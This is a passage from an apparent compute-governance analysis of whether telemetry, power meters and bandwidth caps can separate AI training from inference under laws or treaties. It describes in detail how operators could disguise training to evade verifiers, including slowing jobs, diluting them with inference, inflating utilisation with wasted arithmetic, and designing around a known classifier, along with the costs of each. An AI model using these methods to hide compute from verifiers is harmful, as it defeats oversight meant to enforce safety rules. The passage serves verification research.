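Running the puzzles continuously used extra power and memory, and noticeably slowed a language model on the same chip. The memory test caused almost no slowdown but took up most of the chip's memory, which a paying customer would want to use. The memory test might work better for checking that a chip is idle than for monitoring one in normal use.

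These tests can't yet separate training from inference. The researchers ran them only alongside inference, and training would also delay the answers. They did not measure how often the tests would give false alarms or miss activity. Their method can identify the model of GPU that solved a puzzle, but not the individual chip. They acknowledge that an operator could have an identical GPU answer instead. This would be a serious weakness if a verifier needed to know what a particular chip was doing.

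### What the readings reveal about the customer

Power and utilisation readings contain no code, weights or training data, which is why Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as privacy-preserving. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a similar advantage of regulating by compute, since cloud providers might be able to verify how much compute a customer used without seeing proprietary information.

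The readings can still be commercially sensitive, because HFU shows how efficiently a company uses its chips. Changes in HFU could also show when a large training run starts, stops or fails. Heim and colleagues warn that even some kinds of metadata could expose details of a customer's data.

Faster sensors can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from a chip to recover a neural network's design and weights. Other attacks reconstructed users' text from the experts that a mixture-of-experts model chose. An auditor could reduce this risk by taking fewer readings per second. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 per second.

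Privacy also depends on who receives the readings. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could keep the readings and contact the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For international agreements, Baker and colleagues propose limiting monitoring to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and having the parties vet the sensors together.

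National privacy laws may also cause trouble. Heim and colleagues expect that American providers required to collect information on customers in the EU could face the kind of legal challenges that have disrupted transfers of personal data to the United States for a decade.

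## How training can be made to read as inference, and what still shows

Even a genuine HFU reading can mislead a verifier, because the developer controls how heavily a job uses the chips. HFU is an average, so a developer can lower it by doing less arithmetic per second or by using more chips, and still train the same model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore rates an HFU-based test as likely spoofable, at a cost a state could afford.

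A well-tuned training run at 50% utilisation only needs to drop to about 30% to give the same reading as a busy chatbot. A verifier can't treat a low reading as a sign of cheating, because some of NVIDIA's largest undisguised training jobs averaged 12% to 14%.

### Slowing, mixing and spreading

The simplest disguise is to run training more slowly. Adding pauses lowers HFU because the Tensor Cores are idle for more cycles, and reducing the clock speed lowers it because there are fewer cycles per second. A more careful developer could use software that monitors the chip's activity and keeps it at a chosen level. Rahman and Tajdari tested such a controller against their telemetry classifier. The version trained only on undisguised workloads never classified the disguised job as training.

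Mixing means running training and inference on the same chips, either in turns or side by side. If the inference is decode, the average HFU falls between the levels for training and decode, and the chip resembles a server that handles both prompts and answers. If the inference is prefill, HFU may hardly change, because prefill keeps the arithmetic units about as busy as training does. The developer could still cite the prefill as an innocent explanation for the high reading.

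Spreading a job over more chips lowers the HFU of each one, since each has less to do and probably waits longer for the others. A developer can also split the job between several accounts or cloud providers, which needn't change HFU. Seferis and Fist describe a developer who trains a model partway on one account, then continues from the saved weights on another. Each piece has the utilisation of ordinary training but is small enough to stay under a reporting threshold.

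Seferis and Fist argue that these disguises share a weakness, because a developer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training needs. This is a good argument for counting total operations, but a developer can still lower HFU by spreading the same operations over more time or more chips. Counting total operations also only helps if providers know who their customers are and combine their records.

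Pieces that run at the same time can also be exposed by the weight updates they must exchange. Newer methods of decentralised training cut this traffic by a factor of about 500. Seferis and Fist expect the remaining traffic to be visible for a frontier model, partly because the exchanges happen at regular intervals. They note that the experiments behind these methods used only four servers with eight GPUs each. They accept that their approach would fail if developers could train the pieces almost independently, for example by training separate experts and combining them at the end.

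### Raising inference into training's range

An operator could also leave its training unchanged and raise the HFU of its inference. During decode, a chip could run calculations whose results nobody uses while it waits for memory. These count towards HFU like any other operations.

Suppose an operator has 900 chips generating text at 5% utilisation and 100 chips training at 45%. A threshold of 30% would pick out the 100 training chips. If the operator ran useless arithmetic on the other 900 to raise them to 45% as well, the verifier would have to inspect all 1,000 chips or set a threshold so high that it missed the training. The operator would pay for more electricity but wouldn't have to slow its training.

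Wasted arithmetic would be hard to ban because honest systems produce it too. Padding and wrong guesses in speculative decoding raise HFU without producing any text. Recomputation also raises HFU in training, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that an operator might exploit it. If a declared job needs 10^25 FLOP and the chips carry out 1.5×10^25, the difference could be recomputation or undeclared work.

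### How long to average

A developer can hide more training if the verifier averages HFU over a longer period. A chip that trains at 50% for six hours a day and generates text at 5% for the other eighteen has a daily average of about 16%. Hourly averages would show the six hours of training clearly. If the averaging period is very short, though, a burst of prompts can briefly push a chat server that does no training above the threshold.

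Developers can also plan around fixed windows. In one disguise, Rahman and Tajdari timed the training so that no window consisted mostly of training. Overlapping windows make this harder. Kimpson's monitor, which checks a chip's current against recordings of declared work, examines five seconds at a time but starts a new window every second. In his test, one chip switched between inference and 188 episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught every episode, usually within about three seconds. Kimpson had not timed the episodes to avoid the monitor, as a real developer might.

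Methods that look for the rhythm of training need each power reading to cover a short interval. A large run's power draw rises and falls about once a second, so a meter that averages over a full second mostly erases the pattern. Kimpson and colleagues calculated that this averaging would weaken the signal by a factor of about 100, and they recommend averaging over no more than half a second.

The verifier should still collect those readings for a long time before deciding. In the same simulations, the most effective disguise greatly varied the amount of work between updates. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

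### What telemetry still catches

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises to exploit their current classifier's weaknesses, then trained a new classifier on the results. They ended up with 20 families of disguise, including changes to utilisation and memory use, imitations of cryptocurrency mining, and several ways of mixing training with inference.

Once the training data included a disguise, the classifier caught it every time. The harder test was to leave out one family, train on everything else, and see whether the classifier recognised the missing one. Average accuracy was 95.2% over the 18 families designed without access to the classifier's internals, and 92.2% over all 20. Five families fell below 90%, and the table compares them with the multi-GPU disguises:

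| Disguise | Detection after learning only from undisguised work | Detection after also learning from other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping utilisation low | 11% | 59.1% |
| Steering utilisation with a controller | 0% | 80.4% |
| Diluting training with inference | 52–60% | 87.3% |
| Diluted full fine-tuning, designed against the classifier | Not tested | 87.4% |
| Diluted LoRA, designed against the classifier | Not tested | 42.6% |
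| Four multi-GPU disguises | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |

Gargiulo and Kulp misquote the average for all 20 families as 98.2%, which is the classifier's accuracy on all the recordings, disguised or not.

Neither average measures how well the classifier would do against a determined developer, who would choose the disguise that works best. Slowing and mixing, which easily defeat an HFU threshold, also account for most of the weak results in the table. Telemetry still does better in the comparison, because a job that keeps its utilisation low enough always passes an HFU threshold, while the classifier caught 59.1% of such training without having seen that disguise before.

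LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The updates are small, so a developer who runs large amounts of inference between them leaves very little training activity for a classifier to detect. Because developers use LoRA to adapt existing models, this weakness matters less for rules about building new frontier models than for the draft treaty described earlier, which would also limit further training of existing models.

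The multi-GPU results are the most encouraging, since frontier training needs thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari think the traffic between chips makes training detectable. Their nine readings don't include the fast links between GPUs, so the classifier must be detecting side effects of that traffic, such as changes in power draw. They tested at most eight GPUs, all in one machine. Larger clusters use different connections between machines, and nobody knows yet whether disguises would work better or worse there.

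All the disguises used PyTorch, but a well-funded developer could write its own low-level GPU code and control the chip's behaviour much more finely. Rahman and Tajdari did not test this, so their detection rates could overstate how often disguised training by a state or a leading AI company would be detected.

Some disguises leave traces outside the GPU. In the smart-plug experiment, 36 of the 49 workloads were disguised training. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts with four of the disguises, because they kept the main processor busy. A meter at the wall measures that extra power, which the GPU's telemetry doesn't include. A developer who knew about the meter could probably write a more efficient disguise.

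### What a power probe still catches

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises against their current probe. They split the optimizer update into small parts with inference in between, slowed the job down, diluted training with inference, and diluted LoRA with inference. Each disguise reduced training speed. They ran all four on each of their 17 models, which gave 680 recordings.

A detector trained only on undisguised work caught the split update every time. It caught the slowed job 74% to 92% of the time, dilution 80% to 100%, and diluted LoRA 30% to 74% (95% intervals across the models). When the detector was also trained on the three disguises other than the one being tested, it caught the split update, the slowed job and dilution at least 99% of the time, but diluted LoRA only 48% to 88% of the time.

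The detector was less reliable on diluted LoRA because it summarises a whole five-second recording, of which the update takes up very little. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the update directly. The current dips sharply during an update, and most of what remains is at low frequencies, unlike the current of an idle chip. If the detector labels a recording as inference but the rule finds such a dip, the label changes to training. This raised detection of diluted LoRA to at least 98%.

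The rule is less well tested than the rest of the detector, because its designers already knew which disguise it had to catch. They set its threshold so that it added no false alarms on their existing recordings, but it added some on recordings they had held back.

Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the probe makes these disguises much harder because it takes readings so quickly. Their LoRA result looks better than the 42.6% from telemetry, but the two aren't directly comparable because the disguise in the telemetry study was designed with knowledge of the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp describe no such tuning for their disguise.

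Training a detector on disguised workloads can also make it worse at recognising undisguised ones. Kimpson ran two of their published classifiers on his own recordings. The one trained only on undisguised workloads completely missed a job that ran training alongside inference on the same chip. The one trained on disguised workloads as well caught that job, but it had labelled all undisguised prefill as training.

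Kimpson's check against declared work avoids this trade-off because it doesn't need examples of training or disguises. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training, across five groups of disguises. These included side-by-side training, irregular step times and a lower power limit, but not diluted LoRA. His study and the earlier one each used a single H200, and his tested only one small model.

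The check's weak point is its recordings of declared work. If the operator secretly trains while the verifier is making the recordings, the monitor can learn to accept training as normal. Kimpson found that even a small amount of training in the recordings could make the monitor miss some hidden training without causing any alarms on declared work, so the verifier would assume nothing was wrong.

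He recommends supervising the recordings and then testing the monitor on known training jobs. One faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of honest training, so this test would have exposed it immediately. Another flagged nearly all honest training but missed training that ran alongside inference. The test jobs therefore need to resemble the hidden work the verifier is worried about.

### Whether energy gives training away

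Rahman and Tajdari expect verifiers to have a lasting advantage because training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference. A developer can spread this energy use out or train less, but can't avoid it. Rahman and Tajdari add that inference used less power than training in measurements from Microsoft's data centres.

But a verifier who doesn't know how many tokens a chip processed can't use this difference, because prefill can use as much energy as training by processing three times as many tokens. The operator could also lie about the token count.

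Even a correct token count might not be enough, because the factor of three applies only when inference resembles the forward pass of training. Decode can use far more energy per token than training does. An H100 running the earlier 8-billion-weight model needs nearly 5 milliseconds to generate one token for a single user, while training at 40% of peak takes about 0.12 milliseconds of chip time per token. Even if the chip drew half as much power during decode, it would use about 20 times as much energy per token as in training. With 32 users and short contexts, decode would take about 0.15 milliseconds per token, close to training.

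The stage of Rahman and Tajdari's two-stage classifier that separates training from inference ignores absolute power levels, so it can't use the threefold difference directly. A developer may be able to change the shape and rhythm of the readings without breaking any physical law, so the energy argument doesn't guarantee the classifier will keep working.

Energy measurements would be more useful if operators had to account for all the energy they used. Baker and colleagues propose that operators declare their jobs and that a trusted cluster check the declarations by rerunning parts of those jobs. The verifier would then compare the compute needed for the declared work with a total estimated from power sensors. If the checked jobs accounted for 90% of the total, at most 10% would be left for hidden training.

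Kimpson cites work showing that a verifier who can rerun declared jobs can set a much tighter limit on hidden compute. But the method needs accurate predictions of how much power each job should use, and wasteful declared jobs would leave room for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues expect operators could get around both chip-based and external monitoring until researchers make substantial progress on problems like these.

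### When the operator knows the classifier

The telemetry study included two attacks designed against the classifier, both from the fifth round, when the attacker could examine the previous round's classifier. One ran a copy of that classifier alongside the job and switched to other work whenever the copy's output began to indicate training. The attacks escaped detection up to 94% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari call this a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier.

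That description fits a cloud provider that keeps its classifier secret from customers much better than it fits a treaty between rival states. Neither state would want to be accused of cheating on the basis of a secret program, so both would probably insist on inspecting the classifier before they signed. The operator would then know how it worked without stealing anything. Baker and colleagues expect rival states to vet monitoring devices together, and Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator knows the detector, its settings and its alarm threshold.

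Under a treaty, operators would normally know the classifier, so the 95.2% average is too optimistic. Even the 42.6% figure may be too optimistic, because it measures how well a newer classifier, which the attacker had not seen, caught the LoRA disguise after training on other attacks. If the treaty required each new version to be open to inspection, operators could design their disguises against the version in use, and the 94% escape rate might be a better guide to the worst case.

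A verifier can also adapt. After Rahman and Tajdari retrained their classifier on the new attacks, it caught every attack it had been trained on. They leave open whether more rounds of retraining would eventually make it robust, or whether an attacker with full knowledge could always find another way to evade it. A verifier could also publish its method but keep its measurement times secret, or save old recordings and check them with later classifiers that the operator could not have prepared for.

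A detector is safer to publish if avoiding it requires a costly change to the training itself. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise against their power-rhythm method, and only extreme variation in the work between updates defeated it. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm was much easier to fool. But these tests were simulated, and they covered only training in which all the chips update together at a rhythm within the range searched. They did not model an operator with enough energy storage to smooth out the building's power draw completely, which would hide the rhythm from any meter outside the building.

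## What the disguise costs

Lowering a training job's HFU usually makes the job slower or ties up more chips. If this overhead were large enough, developers might decide that cheating isn't worth it even when it works. For a plain HFU threshold, the overhead is fairly easy to calculate, and it is modest.

### Getting under a threshold

A training run needs a certain number of operations however slowly the chips carry them out, so chip time rises as HFU falls:

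chip time multiplier = undisguised HFU / disguised HFU

A developer who slows training from 45% to 25% utilisation needs 45/25 = 1.8 times the chip time, which could mean running the same chips for 1.8 times as many days or using 1.8 times as many chips for the same number of days. Either way, the throughput penalty (the share of each chip's training speed lost to the disguise) is 44%.

Mixing training with inference takes longer, because the inference adds to the average too. If the chips spend a share f of their time on training, they stay at the threshold when:

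f = (threshold − inference HFU) / (training HFU − inference HFU)

With training at 45% HFU, inference at 10% and a threshold of 25%, f is 15/35, so training gets about 43% of the time and takes 2.3 times as long. Raising inference HFU to 20% would cut training's share to a fifth, and training would take five times as long. The same formula covers pauses between bursts of training, with an HFU of zero during the pauses, which again makes training take 1.8 times as long.

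A verifier can increase the chip time needed to cheat by lowering the threshold. Slowing a training job from 45% utilisation to 10% takes 4.5 times the chip time, and slowing it to 5% takes nine times. But a lower threshold also flags more honest inference. A badly tuned training job that runs at 13% is already below a threshold of 25%, so it needs no extra chip time to avoid being flagged.

### When customers pay for the inference

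The factor of 2.3 is based on the assumption that the inference is wasted. If the inference serves real customers, the company would have had to run it anyway, and the disguise may add little overhead beyond switching the chips between jobs.

With the figures above, a company needs four hours of inference for every three hours of training to average 25% utilisation. Any company whose customers use that much chip time can hide its training without buying or renting more chips. For example, the operator described earlier had 100 chips training at 45% and 900 generating text at 5%. If it rotated both kinds of work across all 1,000 chips, each chip would average 9%.

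To switch between training and inference, the chips have to unload one job and load the other, and in a large training run they have to do it together. Users may have to wait in the meantime. The operator must also switch often enough to keep average utilisation low over whatever period the verifier uses. No one seems to have published a measurement of the overhead from switching.

Most companies that can afford frontier training also run popular services, so they have the most inference available to disguise training. A new developer with no customers would have to pay for decoy inference.

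Real work also gives cover against a verifier who relies on a power meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation such a meter could miss when the operator really does carry out the work it declares. The hidden work has to fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. As a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format, this gives:

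most hidden work = (peak rate of hidden format / peak rate of declared format) × (1 − declared utilisation)

If declared 16-bit work uses half the machine's capacity, and the hidden work runs in an 8-bit format that is twice as fast, the hidden operations could equal the machine's entire 16-bit capacity. This overestimates the hidden work possible during decode, because a chip that is waiting for memory isn't really free to do other work.

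The hidden work also has to fit within an energy budget. The energy per operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's voltage, so the verifier must allow for an honest job that uses a lot of energy per operation. An operator can run its declared work on less energy than the verifier allows and use the difference for hidden work. The more declared work it runs, the more energy it can save this way.

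Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on A100s that a verifier relying on power readings alone could miss hidden work worth up to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. An operator might not be able to reach that worst case, but a schedule designed to use the expected amount of energy hid at least 41%. The worst case fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work under conditions it had observed.

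### Penalties in practice

Gargiulo and Kulp measured how much training speed their four disguises gave up. They counted real training tokens per second, leaving out the decoy inference, and compared the result with ordinary full fine-tuning of the same model. The penalties ranged from 28.1% to 69.3% for the four models they list:

| Disguise | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
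| Slowing | 39.1% | 39.5% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| Split optimizer update | 55.8% | 54.7% | 34.1% | 28.1% |
| Dilution with inference | 56.2% | 54.9% | 54.9% | 48.1% |
| Diluted LoRA | 69.3% | 64.7% | 61.9% | 33.8% |

The multiplier on training time is 1 divided by the share of speed that remains after the penalty. A penalty of 28.1% makes training take 1.4 times as long, and one of 69.3% makes it take 3.3 times as long.

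Deliberate slowing reduced training speed by about the same percentage for every model. A 40% reduction would bring a job that started at an HFU of 45% down to 27%, so these results are close to what the simple formula predicts. The effect of splitting the optimizer update varied much more. It reduced training speed less than any other disguise for the two larger models, but by more than half for the two smaller ones.

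The LoRA figures understate the drawbacks of that disguise. Undisguised LoRA is generally much faster than full fine-tuning, so a developer who had already planned to use LoRA would lose a larger share of their training speed than the table shows. A developer who had planned a full fine-tune would also lose the ability to change most of the model's weights, which tokens per second doesn't measure.

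All of these figures come from fine-tuning small models on one H200, with at most 4,096 tokens per batch (eight sequences of 512). A frontier pre-training run often processes millions of tokens between updates, so it has far fewer updates to hide per token, and splitting or diluting them might add less overhead. Slower arithmetic might also delay a run less if it already spends much of its time waiting for the network.

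Disguising a large training run could slow it more than a test on a single GPU suggests. Thousands of chips have to wait for one another at every step, so a delay on a few can hold up all the rest. The developer would also have to disguise the traffic between machines, which doesn't exist in a single-GPU test. It is hard to say whether the overall penalty for a frontier run would be higher or lower than in such a test.

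Gargiulo and Kulp designed these disguises to fool a power probe, which doesn't measure HFU. If the decoy inference resembled the prefill-style inference in the rest of their study, dilution might barely lower HFU. Their best detector still caught most of the disguised training, so the table shows the overhead of trying to hide from a probe, and succeeding could require more.

### Paying in extra tokens

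A disguise can also be expensive without reducing tokens per second. Kimpson and colleagues found such a disguise while testing their method for detecting training from a whole facility's power draw. They measured training speed under four disguises on an A100 and simulated how well each would hide training from the facility's power meter.

Adding irregular pauses worked badly. At the most effective setting, it hid training in 24% of five-minute observations and made each token take 2.6 times as long. Varying the amount of work between optimizer updates hid training in 55% or 73% of observations, depending on the version, and barely reduced speed, but the model learned less from each token.

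The reason is that larger batches have diminishing returns. An update based on twice as many tokens is more accurate, but it doesn't improve the model twice as much. In one version of the disguise, the average batch was about three times its normal size, so the model got only about a third as many updates from the same data. The other version kept the average batch size the same but made some batches very large and others very small, which is also inefficient.

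Kimpson and colleagues tested two versions of the disguise by training a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens. The version with larger batches needed 267% more tokens than ordinary training to reach the same result. The other version, which hid the training better, needed 93% more. Tuning the training settings separately for the disguised and undisguised runs only reduced the 93% to 81%.

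Extrapolating from the experiment to a frontier run would be risky. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, and the loss depends on how a run's batch size compares with the size at which larger batches stop helping much, which varies between models. Even for the experiment itself, a standard formula predicted a loss of 163%, while the measured loss was 267%.

This disguise also leaves HFU roughly unchanged because the chips stay busy, so a developer who faced both an HFU threshold and a power meter would have to slow the job as well. Slowing it by a factor of 1.8 and using 93% more tokens would take about 3.5 times the chip time, assuming the two overheads multiply. Rahman and Tajdari make a similar argument for monitoring at several levels, since a developer has to evade all of them at once and the overheads accumulate.

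### A run of 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws. It rents 20,000 H100s at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour and reaches 40% utilisation. Each chip does 0.4 × 989 trillion operations per second, so the run takes about 70 million GPU-hours, or 146 days, and costs about $140 million.

The table shows how this changes with different disguises, and what it would take to stretch the run to 18 months or three years:

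| Case | Chip time multiplier | Rental cost | Days on 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 1 | $140 million | 146 |
| Lowest penalty measured (28.1%) | 1.4 | $195 million | 203 |
| Slowed to an HFU of 25% | 1.6 | $225 million | 234 |
| Mixed with unpaid inference at 10%, averaging 25% | 2 | $281 million | 293 |
| Highest penalty measured (69.3%) | 3.3 | $457 million | 476 |
| Stretched to 18 months | 3.7 | $526 million | 548 |
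| Stretched to three years | 7.5 | $1.05 billion | 1,095 |

The last two rows come from Seferis and Fist. They put a typical training run at about 100 days and assume that developers would accept runs of up to about 18 months. If monitoring forces a cheating developer to take three years or more, they call the result "effectively safe", because by then the state of the art will have advanced and regulators will have had time to react.

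Even with the highest penalty in the table, the run would finish within 18 months. For slowing alone to stretch it to three years, utilisation would have to fall from 40% to about 5%. A verifier could force this only by setting the HFU threshold at about 5%, which would flag a large share of genuine inference as training.

The number of days also depends on how many chips the developer can get. With 65,000 H100s instead of 20,000, the run with the highest penalty would again take 146 days. It would still cost $457 million, since the GPU-hours would be the same. A time limit therefore works only if there is also a limit on the number of chips or on a developer's total computing rate.

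Seferis and Fist's scheme does limit the rate. Its threshold for a run of this size would be about 10^18 operations per second, and even the run with the highest penalty averages 2.4×10^18. A provider using the scheme would therefore flag the developer regardless of the HFU reading.

These figures also give a way to check Rahman and Tajdari's conclusion that, on chips with trustworthy telemetry, a developer can hide training only by diluting it or adding idle time, and that the economics of this are "unviable at frontier scale". They give no cost figure and leave the performance penalty of beating a classifier to future work.

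They are right about the most extreme disguises. Some of their test jobs sat idle up to 95% of the time. At 95%, training takes 20 times as long, so the example run would need eight years and $2.8 billion. But Gargiulo and Kulp measured far smaller penalties, and a company that can spend $140 million on a run may well be able to spend $457 million.

The claim isn't true of an HFU threshold of 25%, because the developer can get under it by spending an extra $84 million and 88 days, or much less if it has enough paying customers. The claim could still be true of a good telemetry classifier, if only very heavy disguises get past it, but nobody has measured what the cheapest reliable disguise would cost for a large run.

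### Who would be deterred

A commercial developer in a race cares most about time. The disguises in the table would delay the example run by two to eleven months. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. After an eleven-month delay, a rival could train an equally capable model with less than 40% of the compute. A two-month delay would hurt much less, and a developer who hid its training among real customers' requests might lose hardly any time.

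Such a developer also needs a reason to cheat. The American state laws require disclosure and safety measures above 10^26 FLOP but don't ban training. Complying probably costs much less than the $55 million that even the cheapest disguise in the table would add, so most companies would have little to gain from cheating.

The incentives would be very different under the draft treaty described earlier, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run at that limit is a hundred times smaller than the example. On 1,000 H100s, it would take 29 days and cost about $1.4 million undisguised, or 95 days and $4.6 million at the highest penalty. Neither the cost nor the delay would deter a state, or even a medium-sized company, so the treaty would have to rely on detection and on knowing where the chips are.

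The three-year limit also makes less sense under a treaty. Seferis and Fist call the limit safe because everyone else will have moved ahead by then. But if the treaty had stopped everyone else from advancing, a state that secretly trained for three years could finish with the most capable model in the world. The delay would still give inspectors more time to find the run.

Money probably constrains a state less than delay does. The state may own the chips, in which case the disguise uses electricity and takes chip time from other work. The delay would matter if the state believed its rivals were cheating, but it could accept going slowly if it trusted them to keep to the treaty.

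Some actors, such as a group that wanted a dangerous model for an attack, might not care about cost. A throughput penalty won't stop someone who can pay and is willing to wait, but a shortage of chips might. With 2,000 H100s, the 10^26 run would take four years with no disguise and 13 years at the highest penalty. Against such a group, tracking who has large numbers of chips would be more effective than measuring the chips' utilisation.

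### What a cap on bandwidth would cost

A verifier could also try to slow training directly by limiting how fast chips can exchange data, which is why Scher and colleagues suggest slow cables for their treaty. In a large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and must combine their results at every update. In inference, each group can answer its own requests without communicating with the others. A limit on traffic between groups should therefore slow training much more than inference.

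In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) describe a prototype they built in a project supervised by Aaron Scher's team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They first estimated the external bandwidth that a group of chips needs in training and in inference, for a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, each group needs roughly 10^11 bytes per second to combine its results with those of other groups. A group of 72 GPUs serving users needs only about 10^6 bytes per second, because it receives and sends little more than text.

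They then ran both kinds of work on two machines with two A100s each. Traffic between the machines averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second in training and about 10 kilobytes per second in text generation. Among the inference jobs, image generation came closest to training, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second. They therefore proposed capping traffic between machines at 1 megabyte per second.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a reasonable cap would slow training prohibitively, for example by a factor of 100, but they didn't measure this on a large run. At that factor, the example run of 10^26 FLOP would take 40 years and cost $14 billion. The disguises above have much smaller multipliers, between 1.4 and 3.3.

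A developer could reduce the damage with training methods that exchange data less often. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried one called DiLoCo, total traffic between the machines fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the run, because the remaining traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

If the cap had been a hard limit, sending those 100 gigabytes would have taken about 28 hours. The ordinary run took about an hour and a half to send its 10 terabytes at 2 gigabytes per second. That suggests a slowdown of about 20 times, which is less than 100 times but would still lengthen the 10^26 run to eight years. Better methods could reduce the slowdown further, and results from four GPUs may not apply to a large cluster.

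A cap also places some burden on honest operators. Loading a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights at 1 megabyte per second would take 39 hours, so the rules would need an exception for loading. The verifier could, for example, check the weights on a trusted server and then allow them through at full speed. The prototype runs as software on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as trivial to spoof. Making the cap hard to bypass would therefore require more than the prototype.

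Reinforcement learning and LoRA are also likely to get around a cap more easily than pre-training, since they exchange less data per FLOP. A cap also does not limit training that fits inside a single group of chips. At 40% utilisation, 72 H100s would take 111 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about 13 months to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. They could perform 10^23 FLOP, the most further training the treaty would allow on an existing model, in about six weeks.
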